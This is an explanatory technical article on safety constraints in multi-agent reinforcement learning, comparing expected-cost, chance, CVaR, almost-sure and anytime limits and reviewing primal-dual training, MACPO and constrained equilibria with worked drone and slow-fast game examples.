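# Expected-cost, chance, tail-risk and almost-sure safety constraints for interacting agents

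## Agents with costs and four ways to limit them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. Researchers apply it to robot teams, power grids, self-driving cars and drone traffic. In all of these, a policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) can earn a high reward and still do damage. Safe reinforcement learning therefore measures harm separately from reward, as a cost, and limits that cost.

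The usual limit is a budget on the average cost per run. This is mathematically convenient, but the average can stay low while a few runs go very badly. Stricter limits bound the probability of a bad run, the average cost over the worst runs, or the cost of every single run.

### A Markov game over Dallas

*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates the delivery drones of two companies in the same airspace over a suburb of Dallas. Every three seconds, each drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. It chooses based on its own speed, heading, acceleration and distance to the next waypoint, and on what the drones ahead of it broadcast about themselves. Each company separately trains a single policy for all its drones and keeps it private. A mission lasts at most 18 minutes, or 360 decisions per drone.

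The standard model of such a situation is a Markov game. It has $n$ agents, a set of states $s$ (here the positions and velocities of all the aircraft) and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, each agent $i$ draws an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i$, and these actions form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Agent $i$ then receives the reward $r_i(s, a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The game is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the joint action, not on the earlier history. With only one agent, the game becomes a Markov decision process, the model used in most of reinforcement learning.

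The joint policy $\pi$ consists of the policies of all agents. If the agents draw their actions independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The rewards and the next state do not factor by agent in this way. For example, whether one drone should speed up depends on what the drone in front of it is about to do.

### Costs, and who causes them

Sharifi and colleagues put safety into the reward. A drone that comes within 100 metres of another receives a penalty of 1, and both leave the simulation. Between 100 and 500 metres, the penalty falls from 0.1 to zero as the distance grows. Reaching the destination earns 0.1. Leaving the smaller terms aside, ten arrivals offset one near-collision, so a policy that gains eleven arrivals for each extra near-collision increases its total reward.

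In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) describe a constrained Markov game in which each agent has one or more cost functions that measure harm separately from its reward. The agents must keep these costs within stated limits while they pursue reward. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that any limit holds.

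Authors differ on what a cost may depend on. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, let the cost of agent $i$ depend on the state and on that agent's own action, $c_i(s, a_i)$. The other agents still affect it, but with a delay, through the next state. Their example is a car that runs a red light: the other cars may be in no danger of hitting a pedestrian at that moment, yet the traffic that results can create hazards soon after. The alternative is a cost $c(s, a)$ on the joint action. Two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of one another, show why one might want it. Either crossing is harmless by itself, so no charge on a single car's action captures the danger. (In the formulation of Gu and colleagues the crash would appear one step later, as a bad state.)

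Some joint costs split into a sum of individual ones. If the harm is local to each agent, as when a robot overloads its own motor, then $c(s, a) = \sum_i c_i(s, a_i)$ and each agent can manage its own share. Kushwaha and colleagues give collision avoidance as the standard case where this fails. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) studies collision avoidance for drones and air taxis, where every pair of aircraft must keep a minimum distance at all times. This is manageable with two aircraft, but with three, the manoeuvre that keeps one pair apart may force another pair too close. In some positions, every pairwise check passes because each pair on its own could still stay apart, but no set of manoeuvres keeps all the pairs apart. Control theorists call such a region a leaky corner.

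Agents also differ in whose reward they pursue. Cooperative agents share one reward, so the group faces a single optimisation problem, though several policies must solve it together. The aircraft of Choi and colleagues are cooperative, and according to Kushwaha and colleagues, most existing work on multi-agent safety also uses cooperative agents. Self-interested agents each have their own reward, as the two drone companies do. In the simulations, the companies' policies settled into an equilibrium that kept aircraft safely apart but tended to favour the fleet with the stronger equipment.

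Self-interested agents can share a limit. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider buildings that each minimise their own energy bill while their combined demand must not disrupt the voltage of the network that connects them. Under such a limit, the actions open to one agent depend on what the others do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) describes the same difficulty for cooperative agents, where each policy update by one agent changes which actions the others are permitted to take. For self-interested agents, the natural solution is a constrained equilibrium, a joint policy that meets the limits and from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while still meeting its own limits.

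Most methods in the field use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use the global state and the actions of all agents, according to the definition in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). After deployment, each agent acts on its own local observations and any communication the setting allows.

### Four limits on one random number

Add up the safety cost over one run of $H$ steps:

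$$C = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_H.$$

This is the episode cost, which is random because the starting state may vary, the environment involves chance, and the policies may randomise. A joint policy therefore produces a probability distribution of costs, and each constraint below restricts that distribution in a different way. The formulas come largely from work on single agents, but they don't depend on the number of agents, so they apply unchanged to a joint policy. $C$ may be the cost of one agent or of the whole group; from here on it is the group's. Many papers also discount later costs by a factor $\gamma^t$, which changes the sum but not the form of the constraints.

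The expected-cost constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace its popularity to its form. Expected cost is the same kind of quantity as expected reward, so an algorithm can subtract cost from reward at an adjustable price, the Lagrange multiplier, and carry on maximising.

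The chance constraint is

$$P(C > L) \le \delta.$$

Here a run counts as bad if its cost exceeds $L$, and $\delta$ is the small share of bad runs the designer accepts. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) states the same constraint as a minimum probability of staying within the bound. Wachi and colleagues bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which is the special case where each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and $L = 0$.

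A chance constraint can sometimes be written as an expected-cost constraint. Suppose a crash ends the run, and let the cost be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Then, without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. If the agents can enter the unsafe region several times in one run, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least the probability of any unsafe step. A budget of $\delta$ on the expected number therefore guarantees the chance constraint, but it can also exclude policies that satisfy that constraint.

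The third constraint needs two definitions. The value at risk is the lowest cost level that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : P(C > x) \le \alpha\}.$$

A chance constraint is therefore a limit on value at risk: $P(C > L) \le \delta$ holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C) \le L$. The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Tabas and colleagues, who write $1 - \beta$ for the tail fraction $\alpha$, use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that gives the same number without sorting the runs first:

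$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_x \left\{ x + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}[\max(C - x, 0)] \right\}.$$

The value at risk is a choice of $x$ that attains the minimum. The CVaR constraint is then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d.$$

Last comes the almost-sure constraint,

$$P(C \le d) = 1,$$

under which the set of runs that exceed the budget must have probability zero.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a variant that also applies before the run is over. The anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step:

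$$P(c_1 + \dots + c_k \le d \ \text{ for every } k \le H) = 1.$$

If costs are never negative, this adds nothing, because the running total never falls and its final value is its highest. It makes a difference when a negative cost can offset an earlier one. In McMahan and Zhu's example, fuel consumption is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose a car has a 50-litre tank and makes a trip with two legs that burn 30 litres each and one stop that adds 25. If the stop comes between the legs, the running total is 30, then 5, then 35. If it comes after both legs, the total is 30, then 60, then 35. Both trips end at 35, within the almost-sure limit, but on the second trip the total passes 50 during the second leg, so the car runs out of fuel before the stop.

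### A distribution with three outcomes

Return to the drones and let each three-second step in which any two of them are closer than 500 metres cost 1. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a joint policy produces the following episode costs:

| Episode cost $C$ | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 50 | 5% |

The mean is $0.15 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 50 = 4$. The value at risk with $\alpha = 0.1$ is the lowest level that at most 10% of runs exceed. Zero is too low, since 20% of runs exceed it. Only 5% exceed 10, so $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.1}(C) = 10$.

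CVaR here is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. Half of these runs cost 50 and the other half are drawn from the runs that cost 10, so the average is 30. The formula gives the same value at $x = 10$, where $10 + 10 \times (0.05 \times 40) = 30$, whereas $x = 0$ and $x = 30$ both give 40. Averaging all runs at or above the value at risk, which is how some texts describe CVaR, would wrongly give 20, because 20% of runs cost 10 or more. That shortcut works for continuous distributions, which Tabas and colleagues assume, but it can easily fail in a small simulation with whole-number costs.

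Now apply the constraints with the same number as the budget $d$ and as the level $L$, and with $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$:

| Budget | Expected cost | Chance | CVaR | Almost-sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | met | broken | broken | broken |
| 10 | met | met | broken | broken |
| 30 | met | met | met | broken |
| 50 | met | met | met | met |

The same joint policy is acceptable on a budget of 5 or only on a budget of 50, depending on the kind of limit.

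### Which limit implies which

Part of the pattern in the table holds for every distribution. If no run costs more than $d$, the average of the worst runs cannot exceed $d$, so the almost-sure constraint implies the CVaR constraint. The CVaR constraint implies the expected-cost constraint because CVaR is never below the mean, which averages the worst tenth of runs with nine tenths that are no worse. The CVaR constraint also implies the chance constraint with $L = d$ and $\delta = \alpha$, since every run in the worst fraction costs at least the value at risk. The tail fraction $\alpha$ sets how strict CVaR is. At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR equals the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the highest possible cost, which is 50 in the example.

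None of these implications holds in reverse. With a budget of 30, the example satisfies the CVaR limit but violates the almost-sure limit. With a budget of 10, it satisfies the expected-cost limit but violates the CVaR limit.

Neither an expected-cost constraint nor a chance constraint implies the other. With a budget of 5, the example satisfies the expected-cost constraint but fails the chance constraint. For the opposite case, suppose the worst 5% of missions cost 350 instead of 50 because the drones are too close together for nearly the whole flight. The probability of exceeding 10 is still 5%, so a chance constraint at that level still holds, since it limits how often the cost exceeds the budget but not by how much. The mean, however, rises to 19 and CVaR to 180.

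How much does a budget on the mean say about the tail? In general nothing, as Tabas and colleagues observe. In their setting costs can be negative in safe states, so that time well inside the limits can pay for time outside them. If costs are never negative, there is a loose bound: the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs contributes at most the whole mean, hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathbb{E}[C] / \alpha.$$

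A mean budget of 10 therefore allows the worst tenth of runs to average 100 and the worst hundredth to average 1,000, if a single run can cost that much. Costs reach these averages when the agents do all their harm in those runs, for example because they tend to fail together.

When costs are non-negative and the budget is exactly zero, the expected-cost, CVaR, almost-sure and anytime constraints are equivalent, because a non-negative quantity whose mean is zero is zero with probability one. McMahan and Zhu note this overlap for problems in which the agent must simply avoid dangerous states. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn, however, that a zero budget can lead to poor reward. The choice between the constraints matters when some cost is tolerable, or when nobody can prevent it entirely.

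The anytime constraint is the strictest in the order, because its requirement at the last step is the almost-sure constraint. McMahan and Zhu proved for single agents that a policy that is optimal under an expected-cost or chance constraint can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrarily large amount. Reducing the weaker constraint's budget until the policy complies can leave its reward arbitrarily far from the best. Both results also hold for Markov games, because a single-agent problem is a Markov game with $n = 1$.

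A stricter constraint leaves fewer joint policies to choose from, so a cooperative team's best attainable reward cannot rise. Wachi and colleagues report that it usually falls when a limit must hold almost surely rather than on average. Self-interested agents, however, may all do better under a stricter constraint. For example, two fleets that race each other into a crowded corridor might both deliver more parcels under a strict limit that holds both back.

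## How a budget on average cost is enforced among several agents

Expected cost became the default limit because averages are easy to compute with. Take a single agent first and count where it spends its time. The occupation measure $q(s,a)$ is the share of steps that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, averaged over runs. Over a run of $H$ steps, the expected episode cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = H \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

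Because the costs are fixed, this function is linear in the unknown shares. If an agent spends twice as long in a costly state, that state adds twice as much to its expected cost. Expected reward has the same form.

The shares cannot take arbitrary values, because the agent has to arrive in a state before it can spend time there. If the step number counts as part of the state, every state $s'$ after the first step must satisfy

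$$\sum_{a} q(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and the shares at the first step must match the starting distribution. These equations are linear too. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can therefore find its best policy with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which fast standard software exists. The program maximises expected reward over $q$, subject to the equations above and the budget. Dividing $q(s,a)$ by the total share of state $s$ then gives the probability of picking action $a$ there.

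An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot write this program down, but it can learn to predict expected future cost from samples. The expected cost from now on equals the cost of this step plus the expected cost from the next state on, so the agent can use an ordinary value function, which reinforcement learning normally uses to predict future reward. The probability of exceeding a limit and CVaR do not split up this way without tracking extra information.

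### What survives when agents choose independently

Mathematically, a team under one central controller is a single agent whose action is the joint action. The linear program still works, but its size grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten drones with three speed commands each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint actions in every state. The solution may also require the agents to coordinate their random choices, which they cannot do if they draw their actions separately.

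A small game by Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, shows what the agents lose. Two agents share one reward, and each picks one of two actions. Call them slow and fast:

| | Agent 2 slow | Agent 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 slow | reward 3 | reward 2 |
| Agent 1 fast | reward 2 | reward 4, cost 1 |

The budget on expected cost is 0.5. A central controller can toss a coin to decide whether both agents go slow or both go fast, which earns 3.5 on average and has an expected cost of 0.5. Without a shared coin, the agents do best if each goes fast with probability $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. Both then go fast half of the time, which uses up the budget, but in 41% of rounds one goes fast and the other slow. Their average reward is 3.09.

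The coin toss averages two joint policies, one in which both agents are slow and one in which both are fast. A single agent can achieve any average of two achievable occupation measures, so its set of options is convex, and the linear program depends on this convexity. Independent agents can achieve either joint policy but not the average.

With several agents, the expected cost of a given joint policy is still an average that a value function can estimate. If all but one of the agents hold their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces a one-agent problem, and Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, in *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, compute its best reply with a linear program. In some games, the constraint also stays linear. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent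 Reinforcement Learning*, study two opponents who move through separate state spaces and share a budget on the sum of their separate costs. That sum is linear in the two players' occupation measures. The reward depends jointly on both players' states and actions, so it contains products of the two measures and is linear in either one only when the other is fixed.

### Putting a price on cost

Most practical methods avoid the linear program and search for a price instead. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the training procedure is called primal-dual because it alternates between the policies (the primal variables) and the multiplier (the dual variable):

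1. Start with some price, often zero.
2. Replace each agent's reward $r_i$ by $r_i - \lambda c$.
3. Let the agents improve their policies for this priced reward with any ordinary multi-agent learning algorithm, for a few steps or until they settle.
4. Run the new joint policy, average the episode costs to get an estimate $\hat{C}$, and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Go back to step 2.

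Suppose the budget is 10, the Lagrange multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 0.05. If a batch of runs costs 14 on average, the multiplier rises to 0.7. If the next batch costs 8, it falls to 0.6. The Dallas simulation used an exchange rate between near-collisions and arrivals that was fixed in advance. With a budget, the loop adjusts that rate after each batch to bring the average cost towards the budget.

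*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was an early use of this scheme for cooperative agents under common constraints. Later methods for chance and tail limits use the same loop with a different penalty. If all agents share a single multiplier, somebody has to announce it, which competing companies may not want. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), every agent keeps its own estimate of the multiplier and the estimates provably converge to a common value, so no central coordinator is needed.

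The loop has weaknesses even with one agent. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), designers must either set the multiplier by hand, with little intuition to guide them, or learn it more slowly than the policy. The constraint also applies only to the final policy, so the agent may exceed its budget for much of training.

A further problem arises with several agents. In the slow-fast game, no price makes the 0.71 mixture the best joint policy, because at any price the priced reward is highest at one of the four pure combinations. At price $\lambda$, "both fast" is worth $4 - \lambda$ and "both slow" is worth 3. The agents therefore go fast every time and incur twice the budgeted cost when the price is below 1, and go slow and leave the budget unused when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two options tie, so a solver may return either.

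Strong duality fails in this game. Strong duality means that, for the right multiplier λ, the maximum of reward minus λ times cost, plus λ times the budget, equals the best reward within the budget. This equality holds for a single agent with an expected-cost constraint, but here the first value is 3.5 and the second is 3.09.

Alatur and colleagues found the same thing in a four-by-four grid where two agents walk from one corner to a shared target. Each collision costs 1, and the budget is 0.1. An algorithm in which the agents take turns found policies under which they collide in 10% of runs, so the average cost exactly equals the budget. Under one of the solutions to the pricing problem, the agents collide in every run.

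### Small steps in sequence: MACPO and its successors

In both algorithms of Gu and colleagues, MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the agents update one after another, in a new random order each round. The reason is an identity about advantages. The advantage of an action is the expected gain from taking it once instead of following the current policy. The advantage of a joint action is a sum with one term per agent:

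$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j(s, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, a_j).$$

Each term measures what agent $j$ adds, given the actions of the agents before it and averaging over the actions of the agents after it. In the slow-fast game, the average reward is 2.75 when both agents choose at random with equal odds. If agent 1 goes fast, the average becomes 3, an advantage of 0.25. If agent 2 then goes fast too, the reward becomes 4, an advantage of 1. The two advantages sum to 1.25, the difference between 4 and 2.75.

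If agents update one at a time, each improving its policy given the new policies of the agents before it, their gains add up. Simultaneous updates don't guarantee this, because each change may be an improvement only if the other agents keep their policies fixed.

The identity holds exactly for the current policy, but a new policy also changes which states the agents visit. The algorithm therefore keeps each new policy inside a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the old one. For costs, Gu and colleagues proved the bound

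$$J_i(\bar{\pi}) \le J_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar{\pi}_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D(\pi_h, \bar{\pi}_h).$$

$J_i$ is the expected discounted cost of agent $i$, $\pi$ is the old joint policy and $\bar{\pi}$ is the new one. $L_i$ is the change in cost that agent $i$ predicts from its own new policy if the agents visit the same states as before. $D$ measures how far a policy has moved, as the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence over all states. The other agents' new policies appear only in the last term, so agent $i$ needs to know how far they moved but not in which direction. Each agent in the sequence subtracts from its own budget an allowance for how far earlier agents' policies have moved. The bound relies on each agent's cost depending only on its own action. If the cost depended on the joint action, as at an unprotected junction, $L_i$ would also have to include the other agents' new policies.

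If the agents start within their limits and carry out these updates exactly, their expected reward never falls and every agent stays within its budget at every round. Exact updates are impractical, however, because the permitted steps are very small and the agents would have to check the distance $D$ at every state. The steps are so small because the factor $\nu_i$ equals $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest cost advantage, and with a discount factor of 0.99 that multiple is 39,600.

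MACPO therefore replaces the largest distance with an average over sampled states and uses linear approximations of reward and cost near the current policy. These approximations can produce a policy that exceeds the budget, and the agent then takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler. Each agent weights the cost advantage by its own multipliers, subtracts the result from the reward advantage, and limits its step by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities. Clipping avoids the need for a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters, but neither practical version has the guarantee.

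Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots whose limbs belong to different agents. Both methods started from unsafe policies and soon brought costs close to zero. MACPO did so more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. Neither earned more than HAPPO, a method without constraints, on any task. These scores are from 2021 and are now outdated, but later work adopted the sequential constrained update.

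In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) identify two gaps in that work. The algorithms ignore that real agents see only part of the environment, and the recovery step handles only one constraint per agent. Their method, SS-MARL, represents the scene as a graph whose nodes are agents, obstacles and goals, and whose edges join each agent to whatever it can perceive or communicate with. A neural network passes messages along the edges for several rounds, so that information from distant agents arrives through intermediaries, and it learns which messages deserve more weight. Its output has the same length however many agents there are, so a policy trained on a small team can run on a large one without retraining. In their simulations, such a policy coped with large teams significantly better than recent alternatives.

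When there are several constraints, SS-MARL's recovery step lowers a weighted sum of their costs. Only violated constraints get weight, which grows exponentially with the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. If one cost is 1 over its limit and another is 3 over, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The weights also depend on the units of cost. Measuring both costs in units ten times smaller would put practically all the weight on the second.

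Per-agent budgets also allow the team's total average cost to grow with the number of agents. If each agent may cause an average cost of $d$, a team of a hundred may cause $100d$.

### When a constrained equilibrium exists

A training method alone is not enough for self-interested agents, because a constrained equilibrium may not exist. When an agent's limits depend on the other agents, an equilibrium is harder to guarantee than in ordinary games.

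Altman and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists when each player controls their own state and players affect one another only through costs. Their main condition is a strong form of the Slater condition from optimisation, which requires a solution that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. In the strong form, every player must have a policy that keeps all its own costs below their limits by a fixed margin, whatever the other players do.

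The proof uses the linear program. When the other players' policies are fixed, a player's best replies form a convex set. With the margin, this set does not jump suddenly when the others change their policies slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a joint policy in which every player is playing a best reply. Without the margin, the proof fails because a tiny change by one player can remove another player's only permitted options. Altman and colleagues note that this can happen even to a single decision maker whose problem changes slightly.

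A weaker condition suffices for discounted costs. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2021) requires only that, for each stationary joint policy of the others, a player has some reply that keeps it strictly within its limits. This reply may depend on the others' policy, whereas Altman and colleagues require a single policy that works against all of them. The game may have countably infinitely many states, and the players may jointly control a common state. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023) extends existence to undiscounted totals, again under a Slater condition, for games that end within a bounded expected time, which includes most episodes that end in a crash or at a destination.

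How demanding these conditions are depends on whether the costs belong to each agent or to the whole group. If the costs are each agent's own, such as motor wear or energy use, an agent can usually stay within its budget by doing little. But if the cost is the group's and two drones can exceed the budget by flying at each other, a third drone has no policy that prevents it, so even the weaker condition fails.

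Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to find. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) point out that computing a Nash equilibrium of a constrained Markov game is PPAD-complete, so no fast general algorithm is known. They propose a correlated equilibrium instead, in which a mediator draws a joint action and tells each agent its part. An algorithm can compute this equilibrium in polynomial time, and strong duality holds for it, but the agents need the mediator's signal while they act. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* adds uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The exact equilibrium is intractable in that setting too, so the paper's algorithm solves a relaxed problem.

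### Potential games

Much of the theory on learning an equilibrium within a shared budget concerns constrained Markov potential games. A game has a potential $\Phi$, a function of the joint policy and the same function for every agent, if whenever a single agent changes its policy, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. Cooperative games have a potential, namely the team's expected common reward, and so do some games between self-interested agents, such as certain models of traffic congestion.

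It is simple to show that an equilibrium exists here if all agents face the same constraints. A joint policy with the highest potential among those within the budget is an equilibrium, because an agent that could gain without breaking the budget would raise the potential further, which is impossible. No agent has to be able to bring the group within budget alone, as long as some joint policy meets the budget. Das and Eksin showed in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential* that approximate equilibria still exist under this mild condition when the potential matches the agents' incentives only up to a small error.

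Because pricing can fail, Alatur and colleagues have each agent in turn solve its own constrained problem while the others keep their policies fixed. The group then adopts the one change that brings the largest gain. Each adopted change raises the potential, so the process must eventually stop, and it does so at an approximate equilibrium. The initial joint policy and every later one must stay within the budget, because otherwise the process can get stuck at a joint policy that exceeds it.

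The equilibrium may be poor. In the slow-fast game, turn-taking stops immediately if both agents start slow, because an agent that goes fast alone lowers the reward from 3 to 2.

Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, removed the need for agents to take turns. Each agent sees the state, its own action and reward, and the common cost. If the estimated cost is within the budget, the agent adjusts its policy to increase reward; otherwise, it adjusts its policy to reduce cost. The method uses no multiplier, but it penalises moving far from the previous policy to keep learning stable. The agents still need a safe starting policy, and all of them must run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues concede is a form of implicit coordination.

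In these analyses, learning takes more samples when there are constraints. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gain that any agent could still make by deviating. The number of samples that Jordan and colleagues need grows as $\varepsilon^{-7}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for their unconstrained benchmark, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the data by 128 instead of 32. For agents that take turns, the number grows as $\varepsilon^{-5}$ with constraints and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ without. These are all upper bounds, and Jordan and colleagues left open whether constrained learning actually needs more samples.

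Feng, Dorothy and Fu, in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, return to enforcing the budget with a Lagrange multiplier. They state that strong duality holds if each agent can always bring the expected cost below the budget by some margin, whatever the others do. This condition can be checked by solving, for each agent, a two-player game in which all the other agents jointly try to raise the cost. The slow-fast game meets the condition, since either agent can reduce the cost to zero by going slow, yet its duality gap is 0.41. The theorem is therefore false for agents that randomise independently, though it holds for agents that can use a shared random signal to choose among several joint policies.

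### What the guarantees count

Many guarantees for primal-dual training concern the whole course of training and not any one policy in it. Ding and colleagues measure violation over $T$ training rounds as

$$\text{Violation}(T) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} (C_t - d)\right),$$

where $C_t$ is the players' joint expected cost in round $t$. The sum comes first and the cut-off at zero second, so a round below the budget cancels one above it. With a budget of 10, suppose that 500 rounds have an expected cost of 20 and another 500 have none. This measure gives a violation of zero. If each round's excess counted separately, the violation would be 5,000.

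Ding and colleagues proved that the total violation over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. If the number of rounds rises from 100 to 10,000, the bound on the total grows tenfold, and the bound on the average excess per round falls to a tenth. Letting rounds under budget offset rounds over budget is reasonable for a shared resource, their intended use, because fuel that the players save today is available tomorrow, but it makes no sense for collisions.

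Mixtures raise a related problem. The algorithm of Feng and colleagues returns a joint policy drawn at random from all training rounds, rather than the last one, with weights that can favour recent rounds. In the slow-fast game, the draw can be "both slow" half the time and "both fast" the other half. The average cost over draws then meets the budget, but half the time the agents receive a policy whose cost is twice the budget.

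A single agent can fix this by averaging the occupation measures of all rounds and running the policy that corresponds to the average, but independent agents can't. If each agent in the slow-fast game averages its own policy over the rounds, both end up choosing slow or fast with equal probability. The cost is then only 0.25, but the reward drops to 2.75, less than they would get by always going slow.

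*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) treats the changing policy as the solution. The agents solve the game for the current Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, and simulate the solution over a fixed horizon. They then update the multiplier from the costs they observe and solve the next game. These successive solutions form a nonstationary equilibrium of the constrained game, meaning that behaviour changes over time. In the slow-fast game, the agents can alternate between stretches of "both fast" and "both slow", using the multiplier as a common signal that independent agents otherwise lack. This alternation earns 3.5 on average and keeps to the budget in the long run, but exceeds it during every fast stretch. A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent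 its own multipliers for its own limits and also reaches a nonstationary equilibrium.

Designers who train a system, freeze it and deploy it need a guarantee for the last policy that training produces. Methods with this guarantee exist for one agent, for example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023). For independent agents in potential games, Jordan and colleagues prove only that some round of training produces an approximate equilibrium, without saying which. The designers would have to test the candidate policies in separate runs before freezing one, and each test would again estimate an average.

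## How agents within their average budget can fail together

The expected cost of a team is the sum of its members' expected costs, regardless of how their failures are related. Average budgets are therefore easy to add up across agents, but a team can stay within its budget even when all its members fail in the same few runs.

### Ten agents that each fail in 1% of runs

In an invented team of ten agents, each agent fails in 1% of runs and each failure costs 1, so the team's expected cost is 0.1 per run. In one version, the agents fail independently. In the other, a shared cause such as a power cut stops all ten in the same 1% of runs, and there are no other failures.

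| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Runs with at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Runs with at least two failures | 0.43% | 1% |
| Runs in which all ten fail | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in 100 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% of runs | 1.44 | 10 |

With independent failures, the worst 1% of runs consists of the 0.43% with two or more failures (nearly always exactly two) and 0.57% with a single failure. These runs average 1.44 failures. With a shared cause, all ten agents fail in each of the worst runs.

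In both versions, each agent has a cost of 1 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest. The two versions therefore either both satisfy or both violate any limit on a single agent's cost, whether it applies to the mean, the failure probability, the CVaR or the worst run. Only a limit on the team's total cost can distinguish them. An expected-cost limit on the total does not, and neither does an almost-sure limit with any budget below 10, because even independent agents can all fail in one run. The independent team would satisfy a CVaR limit of 2 on the total, and the other team would violate it.

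Primal-dual training cannot distinguish them either. The Lagrange multiplier depends on average cost, which is the same for both, so training leads to the joint policy with the shared weakness if that policy earns slightly more reward.

Partial dependence can also raise tail risk. Suppose that all ten agents fail together in 0.1% of runs and otherwise fail independently, with each agent still failing in 1% of runs overall. The correlation between any two agents' failures is only 0.1. Yet compared with fully independent failures, the CVaR of the worst 1% of runs rises from 1.44 to 2.26, and that of the worst 0.1% rises from 2.1 to 10.

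Dependence between failures also makes the average cost harder to estimate. In a batch of 100 runs, the standard error of the estimated team cost is about 0.03 when failures are independent and 0.1 when they share a cause. The shared cause never occurs in 37% of batches, so the measured cost is zero and the training loop lowers the penalty on cost.

### Where the dependence comes from

Let $S$ stand for everything the agents have in common in a run, such as the weather or a data feed, and let $p_i(S)$ be the probability that agent $i$ fails under those conditions. If nothing else connects the agents, the covariance between the failures of agents $i$ and $j$ is

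$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_i(S),\, p_j(S)\big).$$

It is positive when the same conditions tend to be dangerous for both. In the ten-agent example, $p(S)$ is 1% in every run if the agents fail independently. With the shared cause, it is 100% in one run in a hundred and 0% in the rest.

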